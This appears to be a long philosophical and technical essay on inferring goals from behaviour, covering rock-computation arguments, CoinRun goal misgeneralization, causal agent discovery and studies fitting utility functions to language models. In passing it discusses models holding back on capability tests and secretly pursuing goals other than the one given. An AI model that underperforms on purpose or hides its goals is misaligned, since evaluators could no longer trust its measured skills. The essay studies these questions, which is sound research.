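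A modest assumption about mistakes can make behavior informative about goals. Suppose an observer of the aunt's eight moves considers only winning and losing as goals and treats her mistakes as random. If the observer considers every error rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, the two goals fit equally well, because five good moves and three mistakes are as probable as three good moves and five mistakes. If the observer instead assumes that the aunt errs less than half the time, the moves favor winning by about 3 to 1. With 50 winning moves out of 80, the odds would be more than 70 to 1.

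Yet an aunt who wanted to lose without her nephew noticing would also play mostly good moves and a few decisive blunders, and the observer would be confidently wrong about her goal. The observer could add "to lose unnoticed" to the possible goals, but how much weight to give it would depend on how well the observer thinks the aunt can pretend.

Simplicity therefore can't show by itself which goal a system has. An observer can use it to compare goals after deciding how the system turns goals into actions, as Orseau and colleagues did when they allowed only random lapses. Two observers can agree about every move the aunt would ever make and still disagree about what she wants, if one thinks she plays badly and the other thinks she is losing on purpose.

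## A stone, and a game agent that missed the coin: goals under changed conditions

Knowing everything the aunt would do doesn't settle what she wants, because an observer can always blame her play on mistakes. But changing the conditions can at least show that some goals don't fit, since a goal that explains what a system does now should also predict what it does when something changes. Philosophers have argued over a similar requirement for computer programs, starting from a claim about rocks that closely resembles the triviality objection.

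### A rock between 12:00 and 12:07

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a simple kind. He was arguing against the theory that anything running the right program has a mind. If a rock runs every program, that theory implies that the rock has a mind.

The programs are finite-state machines, each of which has a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument for a machine that alternates between two states, A and B:

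1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it.
2. Call its condition during the first minute after noon s₁, during the second s₂, and so on up to s₇.
3. Let *a* mean "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and *b* mean "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
4. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through *a b a b a b a*, just as the machine goes through A B A B A B A.

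One can match a different machine just by grouping the seven conditions differently. The grouping, like a trivial utility function, comes from the record it is supposed to explain.

Chalmers replies that the rock reproduces only one run of the machine, while the machine's rule also covers cases that don't come up. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have been in a condition that isn't on the list, and nothing guarantees that *b* would still have followed *a*. If the machine also has states C and D, with D following C, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Chalmers therefore requires that whenever an object is in a physical state paired with A, however it got there, it moves to one paired with B, and likewise for every other transition in the rule. Some critics object that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is an unnatural state. Chalmers doesn't rely on this, because he doubts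 that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states can serve the purpose Lewis had for it.

Chalmers then shows that his own requirement is easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock and a dial. The clock is any part that reliably runs through a fixed series of states, as radioactive decay might. The dial, which could be a scratch, stays in whatever position someone sets it. We pair the clock's successive states with A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is in its first position, and with C, D, C, D when it is in its second. The rock has the right counterfactuals, since it would have gone through C and D if someone had set the dial differently. Every object with a clock and a dial therefore runs every machine that takes no input.

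Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. Imagine one machine that always outputs 0, and another that checks whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it satisfies every condition for being the second. Chalmers finally requires a machine's states to have several parts that can vary independently, each corresponding to a separate region of the object. An object can still meet this requirement if every part stores the whole history of all the parts. With three parts, the object would triple in size at each step, growing to about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks even this object shouldn't count as the machine, but leaves open what exactly would exclude it.

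Not everyone accepts that unrealized possibilities matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that over a finite period every open physical system goes through the same series of states as a given machine. Chalmers mentions a related worry of Tim Maudlin's, that it is hard to believe blocking a momentarily unused connection in someone's brain would change their conscious experience. But this worry has less force for goals, because someone who says that a mouse wants cheese is partly saying where the mouse would go if the cheese were elsewhere.

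### Moving the coin

Suppose someone says that a stone wants to lie beside the gate because that is where it lies. If we kick the stone away, it stays where it lands, whereas a cat that likes the spot would come back if moved. The kick rules out a goal that fit the stone's behavior perfectly until then.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a trained neural network. They used CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The game ends if the character touches an obstacle or if 1,000 steps pass.

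The network trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, earning 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent whose goal was to get the coin and one whose goal was to reach the end would both have earned all 10 points, so the training levels could not distinguish these goals.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

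It wasn't yet clear whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. So the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it each of the 114 times it got there. The table shows which explanations remain after each test.

| Goal | Coin at the end | Coin moved | Permeable wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Fits | Doesn't fit | Already excluded |
| Reach the end wall | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
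| Keep moving right | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Press whatever button the network would press | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Nothing (all outcomes equally good) | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The network also has a component called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the component that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would say that the agent is trying to reach the wall, but the agent runs straight through it.

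To tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill, Langosco and colleagues constructed paths in a grid and applied Orseau's comparison of agents and devices to them. A path that missed the goal but led reliably to its old position got a probability of more than 99.9 percent of coming from an agent. A path that also missed the goal, but wandered at random when it started from a new place, got about 7 percent.

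### What later experiments found

The success rate alone can be misleading about whether an agent is pursuing the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it, so its small advantage may just reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

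Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization became much rarer when just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also coped with coins elsewhere. But in a maze where the target was always within a region in the upper right corner, Langosco's agents kept relying on its location until that region was quite large.

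Sometimes training doesn't even settle which goal would be the right one. Another of Langosco's agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line in the test, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. The training reward didn't distinguish color from shape, so this would be a failure only to someone who wanted lines.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular color and shape in small mazes. Twelve learned one target, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. Each agent then chose between two objects in 276 kinds of maze, one for every pair from a set of 24 objects, with 100 attempts at each kind. Some of the colors and shapes were new to all the agents.

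The training did not require these choices to be consistent. To test whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. They were right 89.73 percent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, so the agents could have failed the test. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and shape usually mattered more than color, the opposite of what Langosco's yellow gem would suggest.

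These preferences are more than a summary of past behavior, because they predict choices in mazes that were not used to fit them. But Brown and Young used only mazes, one kind of network and one training run for each agent, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends. One could also describe the agents as devices that turn toward certain shapes, and that description would fit the scores just as well.

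### A function that passes every test

The trivial utility function, in the fourth row of the table, is maximized by whatever buttons the network would press. When someone moves the coin, the picture on the screen changes and the network may press different buttons, but those presses still maximize the function. As with Shah's machines, no new environment can produce behavior that conflicts with it.

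Robustness alone can't exclude the trivial utility function, because no goal is more robust. But an observer has to run the network to learn what that function predicts. With "keep moving right," the observer can predict the agent's route through a level that nobody has run, and the prediction would be wrong if the agent stopped at the wall.

If goals may concern only the coin and the character's final position, the trivial function is excluded because it depends on the button presses. Chalmers needed a similar restriction for the rock. Adding counterfactuals wasn't enough while an observer could group the rock's states in any way, and he made progress only by requiring the system to have separate parts. The constant function in the last row fits the behavior however conditions change, so it must also be excluded, for example by requiring that a goal rule out some behavior.

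### Which changes count

Any agent fails if its conditions change enough. If someone scrambled the image it receives, the CoinRun agent would presumably run into the first obstacle. A mouse in a freezer doesn't look for cheese. We regard freezing as damage to the mouse, not as a test of what it wants, so we don't conclude that it never wanted cheese.

But some things without goals also withstand many changes. A ball in a bowl returns to the bottom after any push too weak to send it over the rim. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) quotes the AI researcher Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system as a part of the universe that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations". Taken literally, this definition includes the ball. If an observer tests only pushes, the ball may reach its target more reliably than the mouse, which could get hurt or become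 frightened and hide.

She could instead place a card upright in the bowl, between the ball and the bottom. The ball comes to rest against the card, while a mouse would walk around it. This test separates the two, but she thought of it because she already believed that mice have goals and balls don't. A ball that someone keeps shaking might get around the card too.

The weight given to each change also matters. The 59 percent in *CoinRun* depends partly on where the coins were. The same agent would have collected nearly all of them if the experimenters had put every coin on its usual path, and very few if they had put every coin on a side branch. Like the mouse's score, which changed with the choice of target, this score depends on both the agent and the test.

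*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes part of this choice explicit by classifying levels according to whether they distinguish the true goal from a proxy, another goal the agent might have learned. Misgeneralization is a particular risk when almost no training levels distinguish the two, and a particular concern when almost all levels in later use do. However, no level distinguishes a goal from all its rivals. For example, moving the coin separates "get the coin" from "reach the wall", but not "reach the wall" from "keep moving right". The observer therefore needs a list of possible goals before choosing a useful change.

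### Discovering agents by changing consequences

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size, so it is not an agent by this definition. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's method, which considers only what a system actually does, may count the rock as an agent.

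Their own example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The squares are icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The experimenter then changes the ice, the cheese or both, and gives the mouse time to learn.

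| Conditions | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mouse moves as it chose with probability 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Both changes | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese should switch to the left after either change alone and back to the right after both. A toy that always goes right looks just as clever in the original conditions but never switches.

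Two further checks identify what the mouse cares about and whether it is making a decision at all:

- The experimenter breaks the link between a variable and whatever it affects. If cheese now turns up equally often wherever the mouse is, a mouse that wants only cheese stops responding to changes in the ice. Its position mattered only as a means. Cheese has no further effects in this model, so the mouse's response to it remains, and the method labels getting cheese as the mouse's utility.
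- She makes the mouse's choice have no effect on anything. If its behavior no longer responds to changes in the cheese, it was responding for the sake of the results, and the method labels the choice as a decision.

The second check excludes the hinge that rusts stiff in a wet climate. The climate changes how the hinge responds to a push, but it would do so even if the hinge's movements affected nothing. The ball should fail the check for the same reason. If we change the shape of the bowl, the ball rolls somewhere else, whether or not anything depends on where it ends up. The trivial and constant functions don't help a system pass either, because a system that acts the same regardless of the results never adapts.

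Like MEG, this method restricts goals to effects, which is a drawback. A person who refuses to lie no matter what happens doesn't adapt her answers when the consequences of lying change. If the model included only her answers, the method would treat her like the rock.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct agents and goals if certain assumptions hold. One is that every agent makes the best choice for its utility after every change. Another is that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way she likes. A mouse too slow to learn about the ice would violate the first assumption and might look like the toy.

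### The thermostat and its designers

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where the observer draws its boundary. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning.

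The CoinRun agent's network has no memory and stops learning after training, so if someone swapped the left and right buttons, it would press the same button for the same picture and run the wrong way. On Kenton's definition, the finished network therefore isn't an agent, although the training process that produced it is. Langosco and colleagues change the levels instead of what the buttons do, and they ascribe a goal to the finished network because it gets past obstacles in levels it has never seen.

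Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a utility is "frame-dependent", because it depends on which variables are in the model. An observer who leaves out the cheese but includes the mouse's position will conclude that the mouse values its position as an end in itself. The result also depends on the model's level of detail. In a system with a critic, they find two agents, one that follows the critic's advice and one that tries to give accurate advice, but a coarser model of the same system contains a single agent that seeks reward. MacDermott and colleagues add that someone has to label by hand which variables are ordinary events and which are the mechanisms behind them, and that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer.

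### Fixing the range of changes

We could try to keep the observer's interests out by including every physically possible change, but most of those would destroy the mouse, and there are infinitely many ways to weight the rest. We could instead use the conditions that shaped the system, such as an animal's evolutionary past or a network's training. This is less arbitrary, since the history is a fact. But the coin was at the end of every CoinRun training level, so these conditions can't distinguish pursuing the coin from pursuing the end. By that standard, there would be no fact about which one the agent was after, even though it ran past the coin as soon as someone moved it.

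People may disagree about which changes to test, but that doesn't make the answers subjective, since they can't reasonably disagree about whether the agent ran through the wall. Similarly, Chalmers argues that an observer can choose among many descriptions of a computer, because it runs many programs at once, but whether it runs a given program is an objective question.

Fragility is similar. Everything breaks if hit hard enough, so "fragile" means little without some idea of how hard. Manufacturers settle this by choosing a standard drop and seeing whether the glass breaks. They base the choice of drop on how people use glasses, not on an examination of the glass.

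The intended use can likewise fix the range of changes for an artificial agent. Someone who will run the CoinRun agent only on levels with the coin at the end can predict its behavior well by assuming that it wants the coin. That assumption will mislead them if the coins are in random places, and they would do better to assume that the agent wants to go right.

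## Language models choosing between outcomes: one function for many choices

An observer who knows how people will use a game agent knows which changes to test. A language model has too many uses for this to work, since people ask the same system to translate letters, write code and give advice. The observer can instead require generality, ascribing a utility function to the model only if that one function fits many different choices, including choices she didn't use to construct it.

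Suppose a researcher asks a model a hundred questions, then assigns 1 to each answer it gives and 0 to each answer it doesn't. This trivial function fits every answer, but it has no value for question 101 until the model has answered it. A function that assigns one number to each outcome, whatever the question, can predict new choices. If the model picks $500,000 over a kayak and a kayak over $10, any such function that fits these choices implies that it will pick $500,000 over $10.

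Predicting choices is a harder test than fitting them. Suppose a person chooses between each pair of three outcomes by tossing a coin. Six of the eight possible patterns of choice fit a ranking, so hers will fit one three times out of four. But when a ranking would let us predict her third choice from her first two, the prediction is right only half the time.

The gap widens as the number of outcomes grows. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so listing every choice takes 124,750 bits, while ranking the outcomes takes about 3,770. Unlike a trivial utility function, a ranking that predicts nearly all the choices describes them in far fewer bits than the list does.

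### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a function in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. In each prompt, they gave the model two of these as options A and B and asked which state of the world it would prefer, requiring a single letter as the answer. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times, and they also swapped the two options.

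Models don't always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues used a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next. In their version, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of outcome $x$ follows a bell curve with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$. The model then chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\big((m_x - m_y)/\sqrt{v_x + v_y}\big),$$

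where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 84 percent. A program adjusts the 500 means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Mazeika and colleagues then tested how often the fitted function correctly predicted a model's choice in comparisons they had not used to fit it. Its accuracy rose steadily with the models' capability, which they measured with a widely used test of general knowledge. They also drew sets of three outcomes at random and looked for cycles. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets, but the rate in the largest models was below 1 percent.

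Other results support the same conclusion. The larger models valued a gamble at close to the average value of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

These results answer the triviality objection. The trivial function predicts nothing new, the constant function predicts no better than chance, and a system that chose at random would have failed the test. But a program that always picks the longer of two sentences would pass, because its utility function, the number of letters, predicts every choice it makes. High accuracy on new choices shows that a single scale lies behind the answers, but not what kind of scale it is.

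Fitting one utility function to many choices also doesn't show whose preferences the function describes. To map political views, Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted a utility function to each. The functions for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. One network can therefore produce widely different sets of choices. Mazeika and colleagues ascribe utilities to the model itself based on the choices it makes when nobody assigns it a role.

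### The same sentence in another prompt

An experimenter who fits one function to thousands of answers has to assume that a sentence describes the same option wherever it appears. "You receive a car" then counts as one outcome whether it is listed as option A or option B. An observer could insist that these are two outcomes, just as taking an apple from a basket of two and taking one from a basket of three can count as two options.

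The assumption matters because models sometimes pick the same letter regardless of which option it labels. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, it answered "A" in either order. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the model expresses indifference when it can't answer "neither". When they raised the sum to 10,000 dollars, GPT-4o picked the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to 1,000, it picked the car. Averaging over the two orders, which turns "always A" into a fifty-fifty choice, also made the fitted functions much better at predicting new choices.

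Here the coarser description predicts more, so an observer can prefer it without judging what it is reasonable to care about. The dinner guest's observers could appeal only to good manners when they chose a description. Mazeika and colleagues made similar checks and found that the utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, with typing errors, with other labels for the options, and with long software logs placed before the question.

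Other changes to the question had larger effects. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models. Listing the possible answers in reverse order, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often shifted the models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, models compared versions of job applicants' cover letters. Their preferences changed when the prompt called them a career coach instead of a hiring manager, or told them to give reasons before choosing.

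Khan and colleagues also examined the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries, two countries at a time, using four answers that each favored one country or the other. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they found that GPT-4o ranked the countries. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair. They conclude that the method of questioning largely constructs such preferences.

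That is a little too strong. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny preferring one population if asked directly, so the two groups disagree about which answer to believe. Someone who values all lives equally may still need a way to break ties and might always name Japan, but she would switch as soon as the other option saved one more person. If GPT-4o really does give up several American lives for one Japanese life, a rule for breaking ties doesn't explain it. An experimenter could settle this by offering the "No preference" answer with unequal numbers, such as one life against five.

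### A news article, a vlog and a school essay

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task a model was doing when it chose between two outcomes. The model might be writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script, or it might have no task. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

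The task made far more difference than rewording did. When models ranked 15 countries on qualities such as good vibes or democracy, about 77 percent of the country-quality pairs changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Compared with their own average, all five models favored poorer countries in the video script task and richer ones when there was no task. A bare question therefore doesn't reveal a model's average opinion.

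Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes to study utilities. The order of the categories stayed roughly the same when the task changed, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

These two results conflict less than they seem to. *Utility Engineering* models the utility of $N$ units of a good as $a\ln N + b$, fitting $a$ and $b$ for each good. If two goods have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$. Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and a new task raises $b_1 - b_2$ by 0.45. That change is small on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3, and it would hardly affect a ranking of very different outcomes, but it multiplies the exchange rate by $e^{0.9}$, or about 2.5. The ranking of broad categories is therefore much more reliable than any specific exchange rate, such as "ten of these lives for one of those".

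An observer could fit one function to the choices in every context tested by adding the task to the description of each outcome, so that a life saved in a news article and a life saved in a school essay have separate utilities. But that function would not predict choices in an untested context, and predicting new cases was the reason for requiring one function to cover many contexts.

### A ladder of better outcomes

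Another check is whether a model chooses an option more often when the option is improved. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, with the original in the middle. They discarded ladders whose order was doubtful, which left 100, and had the model choose between every step and each of 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times per pair. Each step should be chosen at least as often as the one below it.

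On average across 16 model configurations, such as GPT-5.4 with and without time to reason, it never fell in 59.5 percent of cases. But when choosing between two steps of the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97 percent of the time. So a model's choices may form a cycle, in which it prefers step 5 to step 4, step 4 to some other outcome, and that outcome to step 5.

Four ladders in ten can fail even when the rate of cycles is below 1 percent, because the two tests differ. The cycle test uses three outcomes drawn at random from 500, which are usually far apart in value, whereas neighboring steps on a ladder are close. A ladder also fails if the share of wins drops at any of its six transitions. If drops were independent, a chance of about 8 percent at each transition would make that many ladders fail. A model with that rate of drops is still fairly predictable for most purposes.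 Ajavi and colleagues found this when they used the steps to predict choices left out of the fit. Their predictions ranked a comparison that the ladder's outcome won above one that it lost with a probability of about 92 percent, against 66 percent when the steps were shuffled.

They also dispute the claim that coherence grows with scale. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Cases in which the share of wins never falls | Cases with a significant trend across the steps |
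|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, no reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% |

The full GPT-5.4 does worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and reasoning helps the models of this family more than size does. A model that ignored the steps completely would score 100 percent in the middle column, because its share of wins would never fall. Such a score would be trivial, just as any behavior trivially maximizes a constant utility function. Opus 4.6 has notably flat average curves, with the best score in the middle column and the worst in the last one. Some of its success in the middle column may come from comparisons so lopsided that no step of the ladder could change the answer. A few other models score well in both columns, so this doesn't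 explain every high score, but it makes the middle column a poor measure of coherence by itself.

### Better work for a better cause

All of this evidence consists of answers to questions about imaginary outcomes. Economists, by contrast, watched shoppers spend money, and even the budget experiments on language models asked them to allocate points. To treat the answer "A" as evidence of a goal, we have to assume that the model would act on the preference it expresses.

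Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this assumption on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with four kinds of outcome: lives saved (grouped by religion, by nationality or by animal species) and political policies. The fitted functions predicted 94.4 percent of new choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

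Then they had the models compete by writing an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical failure, or by translating a Chinese text. They promised each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of language models, which didn't see the promises, judged which entry was better.

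Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A translator who cares much more about cancer research than about an opera house may also translate equally well for either, because she always does her best. But these models could do better, since entries written with a prompt that stressed the importance of good work beat entries written without that reminder 76.8 percent of the time. The models also took some account of consequences, because entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no cause attached.

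The function that predicts which outcome a model will name doesn't predict how well the model will work for that outcome. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier research in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and what they refused to do, with mixed results for performance on tasks. The fitted function seems to cover only answers and some advice. A stronger incentive might have worked, or the models may have ignored the sponsor's promise because it was obviously part of a test. Still, those who call the function the model's goal now need to find some work that it affects.

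### What a chatbot wants

A language model may talk about preferences, but whether it has any depends on what having a preference requires. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains its behavior well. Dennett's intentional stance is a version of this view, and Davidson's and Lewis's methods of interpretation, which use a principle of charity, belong to the same tradition.

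Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to language models. They start from the opposite idea, that a model is like a photocopier or a printing press, which passes on what people wrote and creates no content of its own. They argue that the new sentences a model writes can inherit their meaning from the human texts behind them. Names are harder to explain this way, because if a model makes up a name for something that no earlier text had named, there is no earlier use from which the name could inherit its reference. An intention to refer to the thing would explain the reference, and an interpretationist can say that the model has such an intention.

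For this purpose, the overall patterns in the model's behavior are enough, and it doesn't need a separate inner state for each belief or desire. Lederman and Mahowald note that very simple creatures might then have desires, and that ascribing desires implies nothing about consciousness. This view is more permissive than that of Williams, who denied that the robot that looks up every response in a table has beliefs.

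If all of a chatbot's behavior counts, forced choices are only a small part of the evidence. A desire to save Japanese lives over American ones may explain some of its one-letter answers, but not why promising to save those lives leaves its essays unchanged. A desire to follow the prompt explains the letters less precisely, but it also explains the essays, the effect of asking for more effort, and the different opinions in a news article and a video script. An interpretationist should probably prefer to attribute the second desire to ChatGPT or a similar system. But attributing it is close to trivial. Unless we say in advance what following a prompt requires, we can describe almost any reply as an attempt to do it.

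Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have internal representations as well as dispositions to act, so they don't rely on behavior alone. They examine several philosophical theories of what makes something a representation. Under their approach, the program that picks the longer sentence would at least not count as having beliefs if nothing inside it represents the outcomes the sentences describe.

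### Goals that someone else sets

An observer can avoid guessing what a system wants by giving it a goal and watching what it does. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, measures how fully models use their capabilities toward a goal they have been given. A model may fail for lack of skill, so its success rate alone wouldn't show this. Everitt and colleagues therefore test the skills separately, on smaller tasks, and work out how well a model with those skills could do if it used them fully.

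Suppose a model must ship the heaviest of five parcels and can weigh them only on an unreliable scale. When tested on weighing alone, it weighs a parcel several times and averages the results. If it did this in the full task, it could find the heaviest parcel 80 percent of the time. Instead, it weighs each parcel once and succeeds 50 percent of the time. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time, so the model's success rate is halfway between guessing and the best it could do, (50 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.5.

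Most models were not fully goal-directed in the tests, which required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans. They fell short especially in gathering information.

In the same way, a page of chess puzzles could show whether the aunt who lost at chess overlooks forks or ignores them on purpose, provided she tries her best on the puzzles. If a model holds back on the small tasks too, the estimate of its skill is too low and its score for goal-directedness too high. The measure also takes the goal from the instructions, so a model that secretly worked hard for some other goal would look as if it weren't trying. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* observes that the method might deal with a stone that craves cheese, since it compares the stone only with what a stone can do. The parcel formula, however, would give the stone no score, because the stone's best is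 no better than chance and the formula would divide by zero.

A theorem about systems that can reach many assigned goals supports a stronger conclusion. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, shows that anyone who knows how such a system acts for each goal can work out how its environment behaves. The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states, the system can observe them fully, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action;
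- the system can get from any state to any other;
- its policy involves no randomness and takes a goal as an input;
- for a wide range of goals, including long sequences of steps, its chance of success is within a fixed margin of the best possible.

A machine's actions can reveal probabilities. Suppose a switch lights a lamp 70 percent of the time, and the machine gets ten tries. We give it a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button first and then have the lamp light at most $k$ times, or press a blue button first and then have it light more than $k$ times. A capable machine presses the button that goes with the likelier result. For $k = 6$ it should press blue, since the lamp lights more than six times with probability 0.65. For $k = 7$ it should press red, since the lamp lights at most seven times with probability 0.62. If the machine always picks the likelier result,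 we can infer from the change from blue to red that the lamp's chance of lighting is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More tries would narrow the range, and similar goals would reveal the effects of other actions.

This limits which beliefs an observer can ascribe to an agent. An observer could pair any one goal with a belief that made the man with the umbrella look sensible. But if he takes the umbrella when we ask him to stay dry and leaves it at home when we ask him to get wet, he can't believe that umbrellas attract water, unless he is disobeying us both times. A planner works out actions from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from actions and a world model. Richens and colleagues infer the world model from actions and goals.

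However, the picture need not be a separate part of the system. The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would contain it too. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments the system can't fully observe and to policies that involve chance. It also shows that even less general agents, which handle goals with only two subgoals, encode enough information to reconstruct their environment.

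Neither result determines which goals a system must reach to count as general. A thermostat that can reach any temperature between 10 and 30 degrees has as many goals as its dial has settings. It does very well if the list of goals contains only temperatures, but fails if we add "turn on the lamp". A chess program fails if the list includes making soup, and a person fails if it includes multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers in her head. Whoever writes the list therefore decides how much of the world a system must be able to change to count as an agent.
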